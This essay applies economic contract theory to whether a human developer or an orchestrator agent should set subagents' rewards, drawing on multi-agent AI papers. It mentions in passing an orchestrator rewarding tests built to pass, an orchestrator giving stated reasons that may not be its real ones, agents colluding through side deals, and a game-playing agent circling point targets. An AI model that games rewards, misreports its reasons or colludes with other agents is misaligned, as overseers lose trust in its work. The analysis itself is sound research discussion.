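# Who should set the reward contracts of subordinate AI agents: the human developer or a senior AI agent?

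## What a reward contract is for an AI agent, and who can set it

A reward contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that attaches a reward to each result an observer can see. Examples are a salesperson's commission and a builder's bonus for finishing on time. Economists study these rules as part of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) and cannot watch how the agent does it. The same problem arises in AI systems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, in a loop. Many systems put one agent in charge of several others, and someone has to decide which results earn the junior agents a reward and how large it is. The human developer could decide this, or the senior agent could, with or without limits set by the developer.

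### Developer, orchestrator and subagents

A customer might ask a software firm's automated coding service for a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet. A senior AI agent would split up the request and start three more agents: one to write the server code, one to change the web page and one to write tests. The senior agent would then merge their work and deliver the feature.

The firm is the developer, which builds and deploys the system and owns the output. In the economic models, it is the principal. The senior agent is the orchestrator, which economists would call a supervisor or intermediary. The three coding agents are the subagents, which correspond to the workers in the economic models.

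The three parties have different information. The developer sees the finished feature, the test results and, weeks later, the complaints. The orchestrator also receives each subagent's code and report. Neither can easily tell whether the test-writing subagent looked for awkward cases or wrote tests that were bound to pass. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, attribute this gap to how language models work. Each subagent has its own limited context window (the text it can take in at one time), so the others don't know what it has read unless it tells them. Its reasoning may be partly or wholly hidden, and nobody can yet determine a model's aims from its parameters.

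Orchestrators already have considerable discretion. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, describes systems in which the orchestrator creates subagents during the task and gives each one a role, an underlying model, tools and a local context, none of which is a reward.

### Three meanings of "reward"

A human employee's reward is mostly money, but an AI agent's can be a score used in training, a payment or computing budget granted while the agent runs, or selection, meaning whether anyone runs the agent again. Different parties control these today.

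**The training score.** In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The people who run the training write the rule. The best-documented case for an orchestrator comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, give the orchestrator's reward as

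r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The last term scores the final answer. The r_parallel term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because early in training it tended to do everything alone. The r_finish term rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete, which stops it from collecting the r_parallel bonus by starting many useless subagents. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the final answer is rewarded.

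The subagents get no training reward in this scheme. They run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns. Kimi Team chose this partly because the team's final answer is poor evidence of how well each subagent worked, since some may have done badly when the answer is right or well when it is wrong.

Other projects do reward subagents, and people set the rules there too. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorted the rewards in a curated pool of 84 papers and systems into eight families, from one score shared by the whole team to scores for single roles, messages or tool calls. Larger projects mostly combine several families, and researchers had tuned every such combination by hand. In a few methods, the marks come from the agents' own discussions, but a verification or aggregation step still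 turns them into a score. Zhang also notes that the public material on two widely used coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, does not disclose whether their makers train coordination between agents. If a firm like the one in the invoice example rents its model from an AI laboratory, the laboratory has set the training score and the firm has no say in it.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division formally, giving the manager agent and each worker separate reward functions. The manager's listed actions include inspecting work, adding or removing tasks, assigning them and sending messages, but not changing a worker's reward.

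**Payment and computing budget.** Most payments go from the firm that uses a model to the company that supplies it, usually per token (the word fragments a model reads and writes) or by subscription. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that per-token prices can favour wordy agents and that subscriptions can favour cheap, lower-quality work. It proposes a contract that pays for outcomes, and several providers now promote such pricing.

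An orchestrator usually offers its subagents permission to use tokens, tool calls and time. It sets these terms itself, generally under rules that people wrote. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), early versions of the system started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. The engineers then added a scale to the orchestrator's instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The orchestrator decides where each question falls on that scale.

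Coding products add hard caps on the number of subagents and how many layers they can form. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to Codex, the defaults are six open agent threads and one layer of subagents, and the user can change both. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the equivalent guide for Claude Code, gives defaults of 20 subagents at once and three layers. According to the same guide, if the orchestrator names a model when it starts a subagent, that choice overrides the model in the developer's definition of the subagent, unless the developer has turned on a setting that makes all subagents use the same model.

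A cap that stays the same whatever the subagent achieves attaches no reward to any result, so a budget alone is not a reward contract. The contracts in *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) come closer, combining a budget and a deadline with weighted success criteria. An orchestrator can draft subcontracts for its workers as long as the subcontracts' budgets add up to no more than its own. In a trial with three agents and 50 research topics, no allocation broke that rule, and the monitor halted one agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. The agent could overshoot because token use becomes known only after a model call finishes. But these contracts limit the agents more than they motivate them, because any budget a worker leaves unspent returns to a common pool, and a subagent gains nothing by doing good work under budget.

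**Selection** means that an agent may be run again or replaced depending on how well it does. Both the developer and the orchestrator can do this. The firm in the example can rewrite a subagent's instructions or move the whole team to another model. The orchestrator can send the next invoice task to the subagent that did the last one, which still remembers that work, or start a new one. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code a developer can cap the number of turns a subagent takes, but the orchestrator may resume a subagent that has hit the cap. Resuming a finished subagent also skips the check on how many subagents are running.

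It is less clear that selection works as a reward. Ye and Tan observe that most subagents exist for one task and then disappear, so no agent is left to punish. Their system halts an offending subagent and attributes the failure to the orchestrator's allocation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, does let a contract grant or withhold an agent's continuation, and claims to present the first contract model for AI that does so. It also states that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can change in response to it, a condition that applies to all three meanings of reward.

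### The terms of a contract

Economic models of contracts start from moral hazard, the problem that a principal can observe an agent's result but not its effort or choice of action. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) illustrates this with an example that fits the test-writing subagent well. The subagent has three options, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7 to the developer.

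| Subagent's choice | Cost to subagent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Average value |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary care | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Great care | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

If the developer could see how much care the subagent takes, it would ask for great care, cover the cost of 2 and keep 4. But it sees only the result, and ordinary care can also produce a result worth 7. The best contract pays 3 for a result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The subagent then gets 0.5 on average with either level of care. The model assumes that an agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour, so the subagent takes great care. The developer keeps 3.5, which is 0.5 less than if it could see the choice, and this loss is due to moral hazard.

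A linear contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant share of measured output. With no fixed amount, a share of one quarter is just enough to get ordinary care from the subagent, and a share of one half is just enough to get great care. Either way the developer keeps 3, a little less than under the optimal contract, but the linear contract is simpler. Dütting and colleagues point out that an optimal contract depends on exact knowledge of the probabilities and costs, changes with small errors in them, and can even pay less for a better result.

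A contract must meet two conditions. The first, limited liability, is that pay never falls below zero, so the agent never has to pay to get the job or owes a fine larger than its earnings. This suits a new subagent, which owns nothing. The second, participation, is that the agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting the contract as by refusing it. This matters mostly when an outside company supplies the agent and has to cover its computing bill, because a subagent that the developer runs cannot work elsewhere.

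Risk aversion is a preference for a guaranteed reward over a gamble with the same average reward. It matters because a reward that depends on results also depends on luck. The test-writing subagent may work carefully and still score badly because it was given broken server code to test.

### The benchmark for one agent

For a single agent, economists normally set the size of the share by balancing the incentive to work against the burden of bearing risk.

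Suppose the agent chooses an effort e, and measured output is y = e + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². Effort reduces the agent's payoff by c·e²/2, so each extra unit of effort reduces it by more than the last. For a person, that reduction partly reflects the unpleasantness of work. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents need not dislike work, and for a subagent c is better read as the price of tokens and time.

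The contract pays a + b·y, where a is the fixed amount and b the share. The pay has an average of a + b·e and a variance of b²·σ². Under the model's usual assumption about risk (exponential utility), an agent with risk aversion r values uncertain pay at its average minus r/2 times its variance. After subtracting the cost of effort, the contract is worth this much to the agent:

a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·σ²/2

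One more unit of effort earns the agent b and costs it c·e, so the agent stops at e = b/c, where the two are equal. The fixed amount a does not affect effort, and only a larger share b makes the agent work harder.

The developer then sets a just high enough for the agent to accept, counting the value of refusing as zero. What remains for the developer is output minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk. Putting in e = b/c gives

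b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·σ²/2

This is largest where its slope in b is zero, that is, where 1/c − b/c − r·b·σ² = 0. Solving for b gives the best share:

b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

The share falls as the agent becomes more averse to risk, as effort becomes more burdensome and as the measurement becomes noisier. If r·c·σ² = 1, the best share is 0.5. With r, c and σ² all equal to 1, the agent supplies an effort of 0.5 and the developer keeps 0.25. A developer that could observe effort would get an effort of 1 and keep 0.5.

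The formula assumes that a can be negative. If r·c·σ² falls to 0.25 while c stays at 1, the best share rises to 0.8 and the matching fixed amount is −0.24, so the agent pays to take the job. With no risk aversion, the share is 1 and the agent buys the whole project for 0.5. Limited liability rules out such payments by keeping a at zero or above. If the agent is also indifferent to risk, the developer does best by maximising (1 − b)·b/c, and the best share is again 0.5 (ignoring the rare draws in which noise makes measured output negative). This second derivation of 0.5 is probably the more relevant one for AI agents, because training usually maximises an average score and ignores its spread.

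All of this assumes the agent responds to the contract. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) questions whether AI agents have the self-interest that incentive pay relies on. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reports that a principal learned to offer a share close to the theoretical one with an agent already trained to respond to shares.

### Three possible answers

The benchmark has one principal and one agent. Adding an orchestrator between them creates two levels of contracts, and there are three ways to decide who writes the lower-level ones.

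The developer can set all the contracts. In the invoice example, the firm would write one rule for the orchestrator and one for each subagent, perhaps giving it half the value of the faults that the new tests catch. The orchestrator would divide up the work but could not change any agent's reward, although the firm might still rely on the orchestrator to measure the results.

Under delegated contracting, the developer contracts only with the orchestrator, for the finished feature. The orchestrator then decides what to reward in each subagent and how strongly, and those rewards are deducted from its own.

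The developer can also set limits and let the orchestrator choose within them. The firm might set a total budget, a list of permitted measures and a range for the share, such as 0.3 to 0.6. The orchestrator could then offer the test writer a larger share than it offers the web-page subagent on one job, and a smaller share on the next.

No published study appears to compare these three arrangements for AI agents. Rauba and colleagues come closest. They say in a footnote that the designer of the incentives in a multi-agent system is either the human who builds it or a higher-order agent, but they do not ask which does better. Ye and Tan built a version of the arrangement with limits, for computing budgets, but they tested it against agents with no contract.

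## The case for the developer setting every contract

No experiment has compared the three arrangements, so the case for the developer starts from a theorem called the revelation principle. The economist Roger Myerson stated it in its most general form in 1982. It implies that a principal who can hear from every agent and commit to a rule never does worse by writing all the contracts itself. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of the economics of delegation, treats the theorem as a central result of the field.

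### Copying a delegated arrangement

The proof works by copying. Suppose the firm in the invoice example has let the orchestrator set the subagents' contracts. The orchestrator reads the existing code before it starts the test writer, so it knows whether the code is tidy or tangled, and the firm does not. It offers the test writer a share of 0.3 of the value of the faults it finds in tidy code and 0.5 in tangled code. The firm can reproduce this as follows:

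1. It works out what the orchestrator would offer in each case, and what the orchestrator would have left after paying.
2. It announces a rule. The orchestrator reports "tidy" or "tangled", the firm sets the test writer's share at 0.3 or 0.5 to match, and the orchestrator receives exactly what it would have kept.
3. The orchestrator gains nothing by lying. Reporting tidy code as tangled would earn it what it could have had by offering 0.5 on tidy code, and when it had that choice it preferred 0.3.
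4. The test writer faces the same share as before, so it takes the same care. If it also knows something the firm doesn't, it reports that to the firm on the same principle.

The firm gets the same result as it would have under delegation, but it can now also choose rules that the orchestrator would never have picked, such as a share of 0.5 in both cases. The firm gains if one of those rules is better and otherwise loses nothing.

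Mookherjee lists what the argument takes for granted:

- **Free communication.** The agents can pass on everything relevant, and the developer can process all of it at no cost.
- **Unlimited complexity.** The contract can have a separate term for every combination of reports.
- **Full commitment.** The developer keeps to its rule. If the firm used an honest report of tidy code to cut the orchestrator's pay afterwards, the orchestrator would call all code tangled.
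- **No side contracts.** The orchestrator and the test writer do not agree to report tangled code every time and divide the gain.

The principle depends heavily on these assumptions. According to another survey, *Can the Theory of Incentives Explain Decentralization?*, any one of renegotiation, collusion or limits on communication is enough to make decentralization optimal. Mookherjee compares the principle to Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner's claim, in the 1930s debate on socialism, that a central planner could reproduce the incentives of a market. Friedrich Hayek's side argued that a comparison without communication costs leaves out the main advantage of decentralization.

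Someone who favors the developer setting every contract can answer that communication is closer to free with AI agents than it was with factory managers. The agents' reports are text, the firm can store every message, and a program can apply a rule to thousands of reports in seconds. The firm's commitment to that rule is less certain, because it can change the code.

Delegation can equal the developer's best result, but only under strict conditions. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a model in which a manager and another worker share the work, and each privately knows its own cost. The owner loses nothing by letting the manager set the other worker's contract if three conditions hold. First, the manager must accept its own contract before it hears from the other worker. Second, the owner must see either what the manager pays or how much work the manager did itself.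 Third, the manager must be indifferent to risk and able to end up with a loss. A developer can meet the first two conditions by arranging the order of contracting and logging the terms that an orchestrator offers, but it cannot meet the third with an orchestrator that owns nothing, because such an orchestrator cannot bear a loss.

### Loss of control

Where those conditions fail, the subagent's reward reflects the orchestrator's own interest and not only the developer's aim. A principal that cannot see its agent's costs has to leave the agent some surplus, and it contracts for a little less work to keep that surplus down. When the orchestrator writes the lower contracts, this reduction happens twice, because the developer contracts for less work from the orchestrator and the orchestrator contracts for less from the subagents.

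The orchestrator may also reward the wrong thing. If the firm rewards the orchestrator when the customer accepts the feature, any fault the test writer finds delays that reward. The orchestrator might then reward tests that pass, even though the firm wanted tests that expose faults.

Economists have long suspected that such losses grow with each layer. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, simply assumed that they do. In Mookherjee's simplest version of the model, every manager oversees s subordinates and each layer passes on only a fraction q of what it could have achieved. A hierarchy of n levels, counting the owner, then produces

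output = (q·s)ⁿ⁻¹

If q is 0.9, a developer with an orchestrator and one layer of subagents (n = 3) gets 0.9² = 0.81 of what it would get with no loss. With three layers of subagents, the default limit in Claude Code, it gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Each further layer eventually multiplies the wage bill by about s but output only by q·s, so beyond some depth another layer costs more than it brings in. Williamson expected q to be below 1 because, in psychology experiments, a message lost information as it passed along a chain of people, even though each person believed they had passed on everything important.

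Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive the loss from incentives and found that it could disappear. In their model, supervisors divide their time between subordinates, and a subordinate caught idling loses pay for the idle time. If subordinates can't tell when someone is watching, one supervisor can keep several of them working, and the same method keeps the supervisors working. A firm whose first supervised team is profitable enough can then add layers without limit. If subordinates know when someone is watching, they work only then, and the owner's time limits the size of the firm.

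This does not remove the worry about orchestrators, because the owner in the model sets the wages at every layer, and the supervisors only check work and report honestly. The model therefore describes the arrangement favored by someone who wants the developer to set every contract.

Yingyi Qian's 1994 model brings the loss back by multiplying the firm's output by the effort of every supervisor in the chain. If nobody can work at full effort, the product of their efforts shrinks towards zero as layers are added. Mookherjee objects that Qian doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on subordinates. An orchestrator's effort matters directly because the orchestrator splits up the task and merges the results, and a bad split can waste good work by every subagent. However, this loss occurs whoever writes the subagents' contracts. The developer can avoid only the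 part that comes from the orchestrator's own objective.

### How close the orchestrator's aims must be

The size of that part depends on how far the orchestrator's aims differ from the developer's. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared two options for a principal with a better-informed agent. The principal can ask the agent for information and then decide, or let the agent decide. Letting the agent decide is better for the principal unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The revelation principle does not settle this choice, because the principal here cannot commit in advance to how it will use the agent's information.

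In a standard example, the bonus per fault found that is best for the firm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar, and only the orchestrator knows where. The firm's loss is the square of the difference between the actual bonus and the best one. The orchestrator always wants a bonus that is higher than the best one by b.

If the orchestrator decides, the firm loses b². If the firm ignores the orchestrator and sets the bonus at 0.50, it loses about 0.083 on average. If it asks for advice, the orchestrator has a reason to exaggerate, so only rough information is believable. With b = 0.1, the most the firm can learn is whether the best bonus is above or below 0.30. It then sets 0.65 or 0.15 and loses about 0.031 on average, while it would lose only 0.01 by letting the orchestrator decide. With b = 0.3, no advice is believable and the firm would lose 0.09 by letting the orchestrator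 decide, so it does better to set 0.50 itself. The same is true whenever b is above about 0.29.

So the result favours the orchestrator when the gap is small, but the firm would have to know that it is small and cannot learn this from the model's parameters. Uncertainty about the gap also causes losses. An orchestrator that is equally likely to want 0.30 too much or 0.30 too little is right on average, but delegating to it still leads to a loss of 0.09.

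Two other findings of Dessein's complicate the developer's case. The principal sometimes does best to hand control to an intermediary, and keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a later paper in the *American Economic Review*, supports the developer's case. In its model, the expert chooses what to find out. An expert with the power to decide learns only which action suits itself, but one that has to persuade somebody else may, under conditions the paper works out, gather information that is equally useful to both. An orchestrator also chooses what to inspect, so this is a reason to keep it as an adviser.

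### Who answers for the rewards

Suppose the exported invoices have wrong totals whenever a customer pays in two currencies, and no test caught the error. If the firm wrote the test writer's contract, an engineer can read it, see that it gave the same reward for finding a trivial fault as for finding a wrong total, explain this to the customer and change the rule for every later job. If the orchestrator wrote the contract, the firm may still find the terms in its logs. But the orchestrator may have used different terms on the previous job, and the reasons it gives for them may not be the real ones. The firm can change the orchestrator's own contract or instructions, but must then wait to see what terms the orchestrator offers next.

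Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes a similar problem in firms that use commercial language models to support decisions. Theories of delegation normally assume that the organisation can revise its incentives and monitoring when something goes wrong. A firm that rents a model cannot revise the training that limits what the model will recommend, yet its managers remain responsible for the decisions. Park describes this as accountability separating from control. An orchestrator that sets rewards would produce the same separation inside the firm.

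Park's case also limits the argument, because humans at the model's supplier did set those terms. Having humans write the reward helps only if they are responsible for the result, or if the people who are responsible can at least reach them. A firm that rents its model can meet this condition for payments and computing budgets, but not for the training score.

### Kimi: the developer keeps the rewards

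Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 shows that a developer can keep control of rewards and still give the orchestrator much freedom. People wrote the orchestrator's reward and gave the subagents none, yet the orchestrator decides whether to split a task, when, and into what. Among the systems surveyed, Zhang found no other industrial one whose developer publicly discloses training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, though Moonshot has not published enough for anyone to reproduce the full training method.

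Kimi Team also control how the training counts time. Each stage costs the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the longest-running subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps rather than 63, because only the longest subagent run is counted. The orchestrator can lower that count by splitting the 40-step job, but not by adding a fourth small subagent. The training tasks are too large for one agent to finish within its limits, but the prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. It learned to do so from rewards and limits that people had set. On broad searches, the team of agents scored 79.0% on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished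 up to 4.5 times faster.

The scheme also makes it easier to trace results. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, which covers the later K2.6 version with up to 300 subagents, attributes all credit and responsibility to the orchestrator's decisions. But Moonshot made results traceable by giving the subagents no reward contract. Its system is evidence that an orchestrator can work well without setting rewards, but it provides little evidence on whether a developer can write good contracts for subagents.

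### Rewards for subtasks the developer never sees

Many people would object that developers can't set every contract, because the orchestrator invents subtasks as it works and nobody can write a reward for a task that doesn't exist yet.

The best answer so far comes from *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an orchestrator and its subagents together on difficult web-research questions, and wrote one general marking guide for every subagent report, whatever its subtask. During training, a separate language model read the question, the correct answer, the orchestrator's instructions, the subagent's report and the evidence that the subagent's tools returned. It then used the guide to label the report helpful, harmful or neutral.

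A helpful report gives supported information that advances the search, including by ruling out a plausible wrong answer. A harmful report makes a confident and seriously misleading claim. Everything else is neutral, even a correct guess without evidence, and so is any report on which the judge's confidence is below 0.8. Under the guide, a report earns credit for helping to answer the original question, not just for completing the assignment, so an orchestrator cannot redefine good work by giving poor instructions.

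The labels then correct the team's score for each subagent. The system makes four attempts at each question, and an attempt earns a positive signal if its final answer scores above the average of the four and a negative signal if it scores below. Normally every subagent in the attempt would get that signal. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a helpful report never receives a negative signal, a harmful report never receives a positive one, and a neutral report keeps the team's signal. A subagent that correctly eliminated a candidate is therefore not penalized if the orchestrator then gives the wrong answer.

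Wu and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the same model, on a set of hard search questions called BrowseComp.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Only the orchestrator learns | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All learn from the team's score | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
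| All learn, with the marking guide | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Rewarding every subagent for the team's result made their reports worse than before training. With the guide, the reports improved, and the system needed about 40% fewer steps than the starting model. The rise in helpful reports is limited evidence, because the labels used to measure it were also used in training. Accuracy is a more independent check, and it rose only one percentage point over the starting model. Training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot does, reduced accuracy here, but this system differs from Moonshot's and uses a much smaller model than Kimi.

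The experiment nevertheless answers the objection in its simple form, because the developers' rule improved the work even though they had seen none of the subtasks. Wu and colleagues also print the marking guide in full, so anyone can read it and argue with it. However, the guide depends on a judge that has the correct answer. The invoice firm has no correct answer for a feature that nobody has built yet, so its judge would have to rely on test results and early complaints. The orchestrator has information about why it requested each report, but Wu and colleagues did not try having it write the guide.

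## The case for the orchestrator setting the contracts

One reason to let the orchestrator set the subagents' contracts is that it usually knows more than anyone else about what each subtask is for on a live job, where no judge has the correct answer. Another is that the developer can write only so many terms, cannot easily prove to one subagent what another will earn, and cannot foresee every case.

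### Knowledge that reaches the developer too late

Suppose the test writer in the invoice example is halfway through its work when the orchestrator reads the server code and finds that it converts currencies in an unusual way. A fault in the conversion now matters far more than a fault in the button, and the orchestrator can immediately raise the reward for finding a conversion fault. The firm's engineers will learn about the conversion when they read the logs, after the test writer has finished.

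People can be very slow to notice what agents are doing. Ye and Tan describe a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out from a $47,000 bill. A fixed budget would have stopped that loop without an orchestrator, so the case is better evidence of slow supervision than of a need for delegated contracts. The number of agents is a harder problem, since an engineer who spent one minute on each contract would need five hours for the 300 subagents that Moonshot's K2.6 can run. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) relate this to the span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. They argue that rigid, hierarchical checks suit stable conditions, while uncertain work needs adaptive coordination, with humans stepping in when a problem comes up.

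Software could apply the developer's rules as fast as the orchestrator could set rewards, but a fixed rule helps only if it has a term for unusual currency conversions. The firm could instead have a second language model read every message and set the rewards. That would solve the problem of speed, but an AI agent would still be setting the contracts. The orchestrator is a better choice than the second model only if its knowledge is hard to hand over. Handing it over is easier than it would be with a human manager, because the firm can copy the orchestrator's whole context into the second model and pay for the extra tokens.

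### A limit on the number of cases

The fixed rule fails because it can contain only a limited number of terms. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997) model this problem in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*. They treat a contract as a list of "if ..., then ..." statements and limit its length, whereas the revelation principle assumes that the list can be endless.

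Their example of two competing suppliers also applies to the invoice job. Suppose either the orchestrator or the test writer could write the tests, and only one needs to. Each privately knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 dollar. With no cap, the firm asks both for their exact costs and gives the work to the cheaper one. The firm pays 0.667 dollars on average, because it must pay enough that neither gains by overstating its cost.

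Now suppose the contract can cover only four cases, because each agent can send only one of two reports. If the firm sets all the terms, its best contract has the orchestrator report whether its cost is below or above 0.50. The firm then offers the test writer the job at 0.25 after a low report and at 0.75 after a high one, and the orchestrator does the work if the test writer refuses. This contract sometimes gives the work to the agent with the higher cost. For example, if the orchestrator's cost is 0.05 and the test writer's is 0.20, the test writer accepts 0.25 and does the work.

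Under delegation, the orchestrator makes the same report, receives a fee and then makes its own offer to the test writer. Left to itself it would offer only half its own cost, because it keeps whatever it saves. The firm corrects this with a charge that it deducts from the fee when the orchestrator does the work itself: 0.25 after a low report and 0.75 after a high one. The orchestrator's best offer is then

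price = (orchestrator's own cost + charge) / 2

The ideal price equals the orchestrator's own cost. An orchestrator with a cost of 0.05 now offers 0.15, and a test writer with a cost of 0.20 declines, so the orchestrator, which has the lower cost, does the work. The offer is always half as far from the ideal as the firm's fixed price would be, which removes three quarters of the loss that the cap causes.

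| Arrangement | Average cost to the firm |
| :- | :- |
| Firm sets all terms, no cap | 0.667 |
| Orchestrator makes the offer, four cases, firm sees who did the work | 0.672 |
| Firm sets all terms, four cases | 0.688 |
| Orchestrator makes the offer, firm sees only the finished tests | 0.750 |

Melumad and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, delegation does at least as well as central contracting whatever the cap. Delegation does strictly better if the subagent has something useful to report and a change in one agent's work changes what the principal wants from the other.

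The conditions are much the same as those under which delegation matches the developer's best result without a cap: indifference to risk, the right order of contracting, no side contract, and a developer that can see what the orchestrator did itself or what it paid for the rest. As the last row of the table shows, a developer that sees only the finished tests cannot charge the orchestrator for writing them itself. It has to pay a flat fee of 0.75, and the orchestrator goes back to offering half its own cost. Logs can supply the missing information, but limited liability remains an obstacle. In the example, an orchestrator with a cost of 1 receives only about 0.23 if it ends up writing the tests itself, and an agent with no reserves can't cover the difference.

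The cap is also open to doubt, because a simple formula can cover endlessly many cases. Melumad and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a second-price auction, which a developer could program in an afternoon, would achieve the uncapped result in their example. They reply that many real contracts depend on things like quality, costs and the state of technology, which no simple formula connects to pay. The model therefore supports letting the orchestrator set contracts for jobs like judging whether a test suite covers the awkward cases, but offers little support where the developer can write down a formula or hold an auction.

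### Bonuses that teammates cannot see

A developer with plenty of time and a short list of cases may still have trouble making its promises believable. Buffa, Liu and White (2022), in *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts*, study a team whose members see only their own contracts. Two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, and the project succeeds with probability

e₁^α₁ · e₂^α₂

Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Each α, between 0 and 1, measures an agent's skill. Effort e lowers an agent's payoff by e²/2. Because the efforts multiply, each agent's work is worth more when the other works hard. If the project succeeds, the developer pays out a total budget b and keeps 1 − b.

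If everyone can see the contracts, a larger bonus for the server-code subagent makes that subagent work harder. The test writer also works harder, because it sees the bonus and expects better code. If the contracts are private, the test writer can't see the bonus, so only the server-code subagent responds to it. A developer who has promised everyone generous bonuses then gains by quietly cutting each of them, and the agents work less hard because they expect this.

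The developer can reduce the problem by giving the budget to one agent, the leader, and letting it set its teammate's bonus. The leader knows what that bonus is because it chose it. If agent 1 leads, the budgets are:

- developer sets both bonuses privately: b = 2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂) / (4 − α₁α₂)
- leader sets the teammate's bonus: b = (α₁ + α₂)/2 − α₁α₂/4
- developer sets both bonuses publicly: b = (α₁ + α₂)/2

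The leader keeps a fraction 1 − α₂/2 of its budget, which is always more than half. With skills of 0.8 for the leader and 0.7 for the teammate, the formulas give these rounded results, with the developer's profit under private contracts set to 100:

| Who sets the bonuses | Budget | Leader's bonus | Teammate's bonus | Developer's profit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Developer, privately | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 100 |
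| Leader | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 110 |
| Developer, publicly | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 143 |

Delegation raises the developer's profit by 10% even though the leader takes 65% of the budget. The teammate works slightly harder despite a smaller bonus, because the leader's extra effort makes the teammate's effort more productive. If the agents are less skilled, with a skill of 0.5 each, the leader keeps three quarters of the budget and delegation lowers the developer's profit by 11%. Buffa and colleagues find that the developer should always choose the more skilled agent as leader, and should delegate only if that agent is skilled enough. In the 2022 paper, they favour delegation when the agents have similar skills, but in a later version, *Privacy and Team Incentives* (2024), they favour it when the skills differ enough.

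Some human organisations work this way. *Private Compensation and Organizational Design* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the board of Credit Suisse set aside a bonus pool, the chief executive's team divided it among divisions, and division heads divided their shares among business units.

Delegation may also suit teams of AI agents, because a subagent knows only what is in its context and normally would not see its teammates' contracts. A simpler remedy is for the developer to copy every contract into every subagent's instructions. This takes a few lines of text and, as the last row of the table shows, is worth far more than delegation in this example. But the test writer can't check those lines, and a firm that can edit them still has a reason to overstate what it pays the others. Under delegation, the orchestrator doesn't have to trust anyone about a bonus, because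 it set the bonus itself.

Buffa and colleagues show that delegation can be the better arrangement even if the leader can see the teammate's contract under both arrangements, provided both agents are highly skilled. The teammate knows that a leader in charge of the budget will take a large share, so it expects the leader to be well motivated. In *Team incentives under private contracting*, Goldmanis and Ray (2021) find that public contracts can produce efficient teamwork but allow the principal and one agent to collude in reducing effort. Private contracts prevent this collusion.

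This argument applies only if subagents hold back when they suspect a teammate is poorly rewarded. If they formed no view of their teammates' rewards, the developer would have no commitment problem.

### Rewards with gaps

The developer also cannot think of everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to what lawyers and economists call an incomplete contract, which leaves some situations uncovered. They call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers fail to imagine some cases, find others too much work to write down, and cannot get a system to learn some of the rewards they want. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that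 gave points instead of finishing the race.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't cover vases. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because law, reputation and custom add unwritten terms. They conclude that AI systems need to learn to read such norms, and they look to human society to fill the gaps in the contract. They do not propose an orchestrator to do this.

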